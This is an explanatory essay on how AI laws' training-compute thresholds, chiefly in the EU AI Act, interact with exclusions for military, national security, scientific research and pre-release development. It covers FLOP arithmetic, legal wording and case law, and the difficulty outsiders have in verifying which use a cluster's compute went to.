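# Exemptions for government, defence and research compute in AI regulation

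## Compute thresholds and the ways compute falls outside them

Several AI laws impose duties on companies that train a model with more than a set amount of compute. These companies must notify an authority, assess the model's risks or report on its safety measures, while companies below the threshold owe less or nothing. Governments, armed forces and researchers use the same kinds of chips as commercial developers, but much of their work falls outside these laws because of who does it, what it is for, or how far the model is from release. Exempt compute is compute that is large enough for a rule to cover but that the rule excludes because of its user, purpose or stage of development. The important details of an exemption are how the law words it, who decides that it applies, what the user must declare, and whether anyone else can check.

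### Compute, FLOP and capacity

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, distinguish two meanings of "compute": the hardware and the amount of calculation a task takes. Most thresholds use the second meaning. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a very large body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

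A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is different from total compute. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. People easily confuse the two, partly because both are abbreviated as "FLOPs". For example, the Stimson Center's commentary *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the law's threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations per second, but the threshold is a total. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI training.

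A law can also set a threshold on capacity, the combined speed of all the chips in a cluster. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had a reporting duty for large clusters alongside its threshold for models. A training threshold creates a duty only when someone plans or carries out a training run, whereas a capacity threshold applies to possession of the machines, whatever their use. The owner of a cluster therefore cannot avoid the duty by calling the work research unless the rule exempts research.

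### Why regulators start with compute

Regulators would prefer to measure a model's danger directly, but they cannot test its capabilities until it exists or count its users until it is released. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available before then. It roughly tracks capability, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It is cheap to calculate, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing how the model works. Because more compute also costs more, a threshold keeps most small firms and university groups out of scope. Heim and Koessler want compute used only as an "initial filter". Models that exceed the threshold should be examined more closely, and that examination should determine which safety measures they need.

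Developers can estimate the total before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out two methods, one of which works from the model's design. In a forward pass the model processes a token (a fragment of text) at a cost of about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

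training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A developer plans the number of parameters and training tokens in advance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula based on these numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count. The other method estimates compute from the hardware used, and across 23 models in the study, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error this large is tolerable where thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it leaves some doubt about any model close to a threshold.

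Training compute is an imprecise measure of a model's risk. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, often at a small fraction of the cost. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds less and less to the level of risk its drafters had in mind.

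There is also disagreement about what to count toward the total. A recital of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, includes pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later, smaller-scale training that adapts the model). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or depends on the state of the model in training. They would exclude abandoned experimental runs, even though these use a great deal of compute. Under their definition, much research computation would not count toward the threshold and so would need no exemption. Erben and colleagues also advise against excluding safety training, because developers often cannot separate it from training that adds capability. The same problem could affect any rule that depends on the purpose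 of the computation.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps to decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the number is indicative. The Commission's working paper had put the threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Orrick.

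The Act itself sets the higher figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, so a provider below 10²⁵ may still face the stricter duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

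In the United States, the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. It first appeared in the 2023 executive order, then in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California's later statute, SB 53, uses the same threshold.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that, under the draft, the safety duties would apply only to systems that both used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute and met further criteria that the authorities publish. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The government has since approved a revised version, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised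 enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*, so the Korean row below gives the position as of January.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | With the right kind of output, the model counts as a general-purpose AI model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence systemic risk |
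| American state laws on frontier developers, such as California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The model is a frontier model, and whoever trains it a frontier developer |
| South Korea, enforcement decree (January 2026) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus published criteria | Duties to manage risk and report to the science ministry |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is under pressure from experts and governments. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ because it covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below the American and Korean ones.

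### From chips to FLOP

The hardware method turns a cluster into a number of operations:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. An H100's peak is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training.

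At 40 per cent utilisation, 25,000 H100s perform 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations per second. They would pass the indicative 10²³ FLOP in less than three hours, the EU's 10²⁵ in about 12 days, and 10²⁶ in about 116 days (10⁷ seconds). Reaching 10²⁶ would take 231 days at 20 per cent utilisation and 77 days at 60 per cent. xAI had 100,000 H100s in its Memphis cluster by July 2024. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would pass 10²⁵ in just under three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days.

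An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds can use the same calculation to work out the most its owner could have trained there in a year, but not what the owner actually trained or for whom.

### Five routes out of a rule

Computation can end up beyond a threshold rule in five ways.

- By user: a ministry trains a model on its own machines, and the reporting duty falls only on companies, as it did under the 2023 American order.
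- By purpose: a contractor builds a system exclusively for defence, which the EU Act leaves out whatever kind of body does the work.
- By stage: a laboratory trains a very large model and has not released it.
- By size: a firm adapts somebody else's model with a short run that stays under the line.
- By waiver: an authority excuses one named laboratory from one report that it would otherwise owe.

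The European Commission treats research, development and prototyping before release as outside the AI Act, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. But a provider may still have to notify the Commission about a model while developing it, at least if it intends to sell the model. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires notice within two weeks of when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Release can come months later, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for about six months before the public did.

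Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Some bills also measure size by money. The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with high revenue. A small run falls below the threshold, so it is not exempt compute in the strict sense. A very large run by a developer with low revenue is harder to classify, because it meets the compute threshold and avoids the heavier duties only because of the developer's revenue.

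The law makes these exceptions through four devices, which leave different records. An exclusion puts an activity outside the scope of the law, so nobody has to file anything; the EU's treatment of defence is one example. An exemption keeps the activity under the law but lifts some of the duties, often on conditions. For example, providers who release a general-purpose model under an open-source licence can escape certain EU obligations if they meet transparency conditions, and the Korean draft lifted transparency duties, though not the separate safety duty, from systems that a business uses only internally. A waiver is an authority's decision about a named case, so at least one office holds a document identifying that case. A redaction leaves the full reporting duty in place, but somebody removes passages from the developer's report before others read it. South Korea's temporary suspension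 of fines, which Yoo also reported, is none of these, because it suspends only the penalty and leaves the duty in force.

### The same chips, two uses

An exemption based on size can be checked by multiplication, and a waiver leaves a decision on file. Exemptions based on user, purpose or stage are harder to check from outside because these are not properties of the hardware. The same cluster can work on a defence ministry's model in the morning and a commercial one in the afternoon with no physical change.

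Even the operator's own records may not show how much compute went to an exempt use and how much to a regulated one. Erben and colleagues explain that hardware measurements capture all the computation on a chip but cannot show which activity it was used for. When two processes share a chip, current tools do not measure the utilisation of each. To keep separate accounts, a developer would have to set aside separate machines for each kind of work, and slower communication between them would reduce efficiency somewhat. Erben and colleagues are discussing training techniques, only some of which are included in the compute count, but the same difficulty applies to separating exempt uses from regulated ones.

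If the 25,000 chips in the earlier example run all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the owner declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations. The other two thirds could have gone to ordinary customer service, abandoned experiments, a model for the armed forces, or a concealed commercial run. An inspector who knows only the chip count and the declared run cannot tell these uses apart.

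Other checks would help in some cases but not others. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could have to identify their large customers, much as banks do. That would expose a ministry as the user only if it rents its chips rather than owning them. It would reveal little about purpose, since one customer may have several. The study also proposes inferring a model's training compute from its test scores, but this works only for models that outsiders can test, which leaves out most of those covered by a defence exclusion or a pre-release exemption. Protected channels for whistleblowers could reveal the user, purpose or stage of a training run, but employees are probably least free to use them in classified work. The stage may also be undecided during the run, because whether it counts as research or product development can depend on a decision the company makes months after it ends.

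## Defence and national security exclusions

The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes is in Article 2(3). This provision keeps the Act out of areas that EU law does not cover and preserves member states' powers over national security. It exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts systems that are not sold or deployed in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes, as when a European army queries a system outside the EU.

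The third paragraph of Article 2 still has its 2024 wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the article in July 2026, but only by rewriting two other paragraphs and adding a new one.

### The wording of the military clause

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they serve an excluded purpose. The exemption therefore depends on how a system is used, so a system that is exempt when an army uses it can be subject to the Act when a hospital does.

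The three activities that count are placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define these terms, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU in the course of business, paid or free, including through cloud access. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, or starting to use one's own. Use means any later operation of the system.

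The military exclusion in the final EU AI Act does not list development, although the first draft did. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper on the draft by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes the Commission's proposal, which exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A developer's intention might have been enough to exempt a system under that wording. Now a firm that built a system with the army in mind must still consider the purpose for which it is selling it.

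The strictest condition in the clause is the word "exclusively". A company that offers one system for both national security and police work must make the system comply with the Act. The Commission's example is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance from street cameras. Each buyer's use is tested separately from the seller's offer, so an intelligence service that buys the same product may still use it outside the Act, because it uses the product only for national security.

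This reading comes from Recital 24 of the EU AI Act (2024). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves. Recital 24 also covers a military system that is later used for another purpose, such as humanitarian work or policing. Even temporary use for another purpose brings the system within the Act, and whoever uses it that way should ensure that it complies.

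Moving a civilian product into military use is easier than moving a military product into civilian use. The phrase "with or without modification" lets an army use a civilian product outside the Act even if it adapts it first. The seller keeps its duties from the civilian sale. If a developer trains a large model for the general market and a defence ministry later buys access, the Commission may therefore already know about the original training run. But the Act does not cover any further training the ministry does on its own copy for military use, however much compute it takes.

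The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that a private contractor can rely on the exclusion just as a ministry can. It also means that a body does not qualify for the exclusion simply by being a security body. The Commission considers that the Act applies to the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, and to the ordinary work of national police forces.

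### A model trained only for a defence ministry

The military clause names only AI systems, whereas the article's two research clauses name "AI systems or AI models". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's distinction, under which a model has parameters that stay fixed after training and a system adds the components needed to operate it. Duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach the organisation that deploys it. The EU's compute thresholds apply to models, which the military clause does not name.

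Suppose a ministry trains a general-purpose model on its own chips and keeps it. The Act covers those who place general-purpose models on the market, but it covers those who put something into service only if that thing is a system. The ministry has not supplied its model to anyone, so it appears to have no obligations as a model provider and needs no exclusion for the model. It does need an exclusion for any system it builds around the model, and the military clause provides one.

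The position is less clear if a firm trains the model and sells it to the ministry. On a literal reading, the firm has placed a general-purpose model on the market because it has supplied it in the course of business. The military clause covers systems, not models, so it would not exempt the model. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm would have to meet the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

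The firm has at least two answers. It can point to the opening part of the same paragraph, which doesn't mention systems and protects the member states' powers over national security whatever "type of entity" they entrust with the work. That argument is good if a state commissioned the model, but weaker if the firm trained it on its own initiative and then sought defence customers, because no state had entrusted it with anything. The firm could also deliver the model as part of a finished system and argue that an exclusion for the whole system must cover its parts.

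The article's wording counts against both answers. Legislators wrote "AI models" into the research clauses but not the military one, and they did not add the words when they amended the article in 2026. But it would be strange for the Act to exempt a weapons-targeting system while requiring a filing about the model inside it, so the wider reading is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. Article 2 has no procedure for claiming the exclusion, so a firm relying on the wider reading files nothing.

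### One model, three users

In a hypothetical case, a firm trains a general-purpose model under contract to a defence ministry, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The run would take about 35 days on the cluster of 25,000 H100s described earlier. The firm delivers the model inside a system for analysing military intelligence. The ministry later lets a police force use the system in criminal investigations, and after that the firm sells the model to civilian companies.

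| Step | Does the Act apply? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm supplies the ministry | Not to the system; unclear for the model inside it | Nobody, unless the literal reading is right, in which case the firm |
| The police force uses the system | Yes, to the system as the police use it | The police force |
| The firm sells the model to civilian companies | Yes, to the model and to the systems that customers build on it | The firm for the model; providers and deployers for those systems |

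The ministry's own use stays outside the Act at all three steps.

At the second step, the police force becomes responsible for ensuring that the system complies with the Act. Recital 24 gives this responsibility to whoever uses a former military system for another purpose, and the European Commission expects compliance to be verified before the first such use. Some of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including the one on predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. Requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes several police uses, take effect later. To meet them, the force may need documents about training data that the firm never had to write and that the ministry may regard as secret.

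No one is clearly responsible for the model-level duties at this point. The police did not train the model and could hardly assess its systemic risks, and the firm has sold nothing new. If the police hire a contractor to adapt the model, the contractor would become a model provider under the Commission's rule of thumb only by using more than a third of the original compute. That is 10²⁵ FLOP here, and few police projects will come near it.

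Small changes to the facts would change the outcome. If the firm had offered the system to both the ministry and the police from the start, the offer would have had a mixed purpose, and the firm itself would have had to make the system comply with the Act. If the police were carrying out a task for the intelligence service, such as gathering intelligence on a threat to the state, their use of the system would be outside the Act.

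At the third step, the firm is now the provider of a general-purpose model that is presumed to pose systemic risk because of its training compute. It must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and meet the usual transparency and copyright duties for general-purpose models. The Commission says it has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Even here, it is unclear when the two-week notification period starts. The sensible reading is that it starts when the firm decides on a civilian sale. But the wording does not provide for a model that changes purpose after training, and the firm has known the model's size since before training began, so the period may seem to have expired long ago.

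The compliance deadline also depends on whether the first sale placed the model on the market. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the ministry took delivery in June 2025 and that delivery placed the model on the market, the firm has until 2027. If the delivery did not, the civilian sale is the first placement and the duties apply at once. A firm might therefore want to argue one year that its military sale was outside the Act, and the next year that the same sale placed the model on the market.

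### Arguments for the exclusion and the replies

The main legal argument for the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites it for both military and national security purposes. The recital also gives a practical argument, the "operational needs" of national security work. Through a notification under the Act, an EU body would learn that a particular ministry was about to obtain a model of a particular size. Some governments would consider that fact alone secret, and a single breach of the Commission's files could reveal it for all of them.

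Critics reply that the Court of Justice has not allowed member states to remove an activity from EU law merely by invoking national security. The leading case is *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), about national laws that made communications companies retain data on their customers. As ECNL points out, the Court held that a security purpose cannot by itself "render EU law inapplicable". The Court also defined national security for the first time, as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. In later judgments that the Commission cites, the Court found that neither road safety nor the organisation of the courts was a matter of national security.

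In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads the *La Quadrature du Net* ruling as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity. On this reading, EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" removes this distinction, and in her view it arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act. She adds that the member states responded to the ruling in 2021 by trying to put nearly the same wording into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

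The member states have an untested answer to this. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments were trying to escape EU rules that already covered the companies. In the AI Act, the legislators decided how far the rules should reach, and an EU law does not have to regulate everything the treaties allow. On that view, the case law limits the part of the paragraph that rests on national competence but has less to do with the military clause. If the Court disagreed, a contractor training a model for a ministry would lose much of its protection, while a ministry training its own would keep it.

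National security is also hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. The Court treats a threat to national security as different in its nature and seriousness from the general, permanent risk of disorder or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a developer can apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because the test depends on circumstances that have not yet arisen. ECNL had made a similar point about the draft, arguing that a developer will not build one version of a tool for investigating a drug gang and another for investigating a bomb threat. Its example is Pegasus, the NSO Group's spyware, which is nominally a national security product but which users allegedly also deployed and abused in law enforcement.

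The argument from international law applies to a narrower set of activities. Recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. International humanitarian law, the part that covers armed conflict, governs how armed forces choose targets and protect civilians. ECNL asked what this had to do with peacekeeping or humanitarian missions, where an army might use face and emotion recognition on civilians without using force at all. International humanitarian law also deals with how a force uses its weapons, and has no equivalent of the AI Act's notice that a very large model is in training.

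ECNL proposed narrowing the exclusion rather than removing it entirely. It wanted the military part limited to operations with military or defence implications that fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also wanted EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, to keep applying to national security uses, with a test of necessity and proportionality in each case. The final text includes neither limit. ECNL had also raised the question of whether the exclusion would cover a private firm that develops a military system without a government contract. Under the final text, the exclusion applies if the firm sells the system exclusively for military purposes.

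Other laws still cover some of what the AI Act excludes. According to Vogiatzoglou, EU data protection law continues to apply where a security project involves private companies, for example because an internet provider first collected the data. A firm that trains a model on personal data for a ministry may therefore have to answer to a data protection authority. But that authority would examine how the firm handled people's data, and would have no particular reason to ask how many FLOP the training run used or what the model can do.

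How much compute the exclusion exempts also depends on whether suppliers will meet the "exclusively" test. Vogiatzoglou thinks many will not, because security agencies often lack the money and staff to build AI without industry, and a supplier serving both civilian and security markets would need at least two systems, one compliant and one not. She suspects the exclusion "might serve more as a power play". But separate products may cost less than she assumes. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a provider can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, though frontier models may be an exception. If so, a firm could offer a defence edition of its civilian system at little extra cost.

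A defence edition of this sort would not hide the original training run, because the firm would still have regulatory duties for the civilian model. The exemption would hide only runs with no civilian product. The number of such runs depends mainly on what governments will pay for, since the firm cannot recover training costs from other customers.

### Movement between military and civilian use

The exclusion relies on someone noticing when a system changes purpose. For *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) interviewed researchers, lawyers and campaigners who disagreed about whether this is realistic. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told her that the line between civilian and military AI is "increasingly blurred", partly because some companies supply both armies and police forces. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued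 that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data, trained the model or made its design choices.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI has no governance in the meantime. Defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that he called "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and a single check would soon be out of date. Gambula fairly answers the claim that military AI is ungoverned, but he answers Ajanovic less well, since military certification tests whether a system works for the armed forces, and the AI Act gives civilian regulators no right to see the results.

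Besliu found that no single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund once their projects end. The Commission told her that the fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula attributes the absence of central oversight to the member states' sovereignty, the same principle that supports the exclusion. The fund pays for AI projects including FaRADAI, worth €18 million, and EU-GUARDIAN, worth €13.5 million. Two of the companies involved, Hensoldt and Indra, also develop technology with both military and civilian uses. Besliu found no evidence that either had moved a funded system into civilian use, and Hensoldt denied that its mission computers had been moved in this way.

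These projects are small compared with a frontier training run, and Besliu's interviewees were talking mostly about surveillance and military equipment. The same problem would be more serious for a large general-purpose model, because its holder can copy the parameters and build a civilian product that may look nothing like the original military system. If the firm never notified anyone of the original run, a regulator would have no earlier record to compare with the firm's later account of how it trained the product.

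### The Council of Europe's convention and other national laws

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. Its Article 3 also has an exclusion for national security. Vogiatzoglou finds this especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, from the same organisation, has no such exclusion. The AI convention partly offsets the exclusion by restating states' existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its explanatory report lists the relevant human rights treaties. A state that breaches those treaties with a military AI system is still liable.

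That liability arises after someone's rights have been violated and gives no one notice of a training run. The convention would not provide such notice even without the exclusion. Schwab and colleagues found that its provisions on risk address AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models. Unlike the EU exclusion, the convention's exclusion does not remove a duty linked to compute, because the convention contains no such duty.

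In a mapping published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of the EU and nineteen countries or territories, none of them home to a frontier developer by the study's definition. They left defence out of the study because, they report, exclusions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". They did not count the exclusions or compare their wording, so the mapping does not establish that all twenty jurisdictions have one. They explain that a count would be unreliable because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist.

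The study found that civilian law in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions defines general-purpose AI or something close to it, but fifteen of these only describe the technology or its output. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger, such as training compute, or let an authority designate a model, and only they impose economy-wide, binding duties on providers to assess systemic risk. Elsewhere in the sample, a defence exclusion exempts little compute, because no binding rule would have applied to a model on account of its size. That could change in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, where bills would require providers to carry out assessments.

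## Research exemptions

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions that people often confuse. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and used only for science. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model, including a commercial one, until its release or first use. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the "scientific-use exemption" and Article 2(8) the "development-phase exemption", though the Act does not use these names.

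A separate provision, Article 3(63), matters more for compute thresholds. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model outside the definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, however much compute its training used.

| Provision | What it leaves out | Condition | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
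| Article 2(6) | A system or model, and its output | Science is the only purpose of both its development and its use | Use for anything else |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work | The work comes before release or first use and involves no real-world testing | Release, or first use for the intended purpose |
| Article 3(63) | A model, from the definition of a general-purpose model | Its use is research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market | Placing the model on the market |

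All three are exclusions in the strict sense, so a developer that relies on one does not have to file anything. The European Parliament and Council did not change their wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### Science as the sole purpose

Article 2(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, exempts a system or model only if the developer made it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university that builds a tool for analysing cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory meets both conditions. The exemption ends if a hospital then uses the tool to diagnose patients.

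The outcome is less sensible when a product becomes a research tool. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The exemption does not apply, because the company did not develop the system solely for science. They consider it unclear whether the exemption applies when developers start building a commercial system but decide during development to finish it purely for research. The Act would apply on a literal reading, although the finished system is no different from one always meant for science.

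Recital 25, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, supports the strict reading because it keeps any other AI system that researchers may use subject to the Act. Recital 109 is more lenient and would exempt people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models. But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(6) requires a scientific purpose at both stages.

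The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues found no harmonised definition elsewhere in EU law. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented research" separately, and Pistillo infers that such research cannot qualify under Article 2(6). He looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves a production process, and may run at full industrial scale.

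Applied to AI, this comparison gives two tests, one of scale and one of purpose. Pistillo thinks that research on "model organisms" and mechanistic interpretability would probably pass both. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. His examples of product-oriented research include improving the efficiency of AI chips and finding training methods that fix weaknesses in existing products.

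REACH sets a quantity above which work no longer counts as scientific research. Article 2(6) has no such limit, so a training run of any size could in principle qualify. If a court borrowed the idea of laboratory scale, a run above 10²⁵ FLOP would be hard to defend as scientific. Pistillo doubts that the comparison can go that far, because some pure science is done on a very large scale. For example, one paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, from a collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had about 3,000 authors. He also notes that EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, covering technological development and privately funded work, and does not mention scale.

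However, purpose alone is a weak test. A researcher may study a new learning method out of curiosity, and a company may then build its next product on the result. Meszaros and colleagues add that some public funders require universities to work with companies before anyone knows whether the research has a use. They ask whether a model that began as pure research loses its exemption retroactively once it proves commercially valuable, or whether nobody may ever use it outside research, and the Act resolves neither question.

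### Development before release

The exemption in Article 2(8) applies to commercial developers as well as scientists. A company that plans from the start to sell a model can still rely on the exemption while developing it. The main limit is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Such testing has its own rules, including requirements for consent from participants and approval from the authorities.

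The Act defines real-world testing but not the phrase "real-world conditions", so it can be unclear whether a project is exempt. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that sits in a hospital room, records conversations between doctors and patients, and sends them to a laboratory without showing anyone its predictions. The developer could call this data collection for research. Meszaros and colleagues think it may still be real-world testing, because the developer is trying out the system for its intended purpose. If the developer were only checking the hardware or the data connection, the work might remain exempt.

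Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways a developer might try to avoid the testing rules. It could hire a company in India to test the system on patients there, or feed small amounts of live data into what it describes as a simulation. It could also split a product into several systems and seek approval to test only one, while the others learn from the same data in the laboratory. They expect these schemes to fail where they affect people in the EU, because the Act can apply to providers and systems abroad. The examples show where the wording is weak, but they are hypothetical and so give no evidence of how often anyone exploits it.

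These limits have little effect on training compute. Training happens in a data centre, usually without patients or other members of the public, so a developer can complete a run of any size without real-world testing. It is also uncertain whether Article 2(8) covers the whole run. Pistillo divides development into early experiments and planning, pre-training, and later training that improves the model, and says the exemption could cover all of these or only some.

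Pistillo's analysis suggests that Article 2(8) may add little to the Act, confirming its scope more than restricting it. Article 2(1) already makes most duties depend on placing something on the market, putting it into service or using it, so work before those events would largely fall outside the Act even without an exemption. Article 2(8) does make the position clearer for developers, and its last sentence excludes real-world testing from the exemption.

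The exemption also protects developers less than it appears to if their product eventually reaches the market. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and Council, developers of high-risk systems that learn from data must use training data that meets quality criteria. A developer that ignores those criteria during the exempt stage may be unable to sell the result. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Pistillo cites the EU's Code of Practice, under which providers that sign it should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company therefore has to consider the Act during training if it intends to release its model, but has much less reason to if it never intends to.

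Academic groups can lose these exemptions without selling anything. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) explain that research institutions have to comply when they release a model as a finished product. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers in many more cases, for example when they put a public demonstration online.

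### Models used only inside the company

It is still an open question whether the Act covers a very large model that a company trains and keeps for its own staff. In a December 2025 preprint, Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that internal use generally brings a model or system within the Act, unless the company developed it and uses it solely for scientific research.

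Pistillo's argument is strongest for AI systems. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal coding assistant to its staff in Paris seems to fit this definition. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and it does not require the user and the developer to be different organisations. It can also apply to a system that the company runs abroad if people use the output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that uses an internal system to automate AI research and shares the results with staff in Europe.

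The argument is harder for general-purpose models, because duties on those models begin only when the provider places them on the market. Pistillo considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that includes making a model available for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, since they give using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. But Pistillo accepts that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

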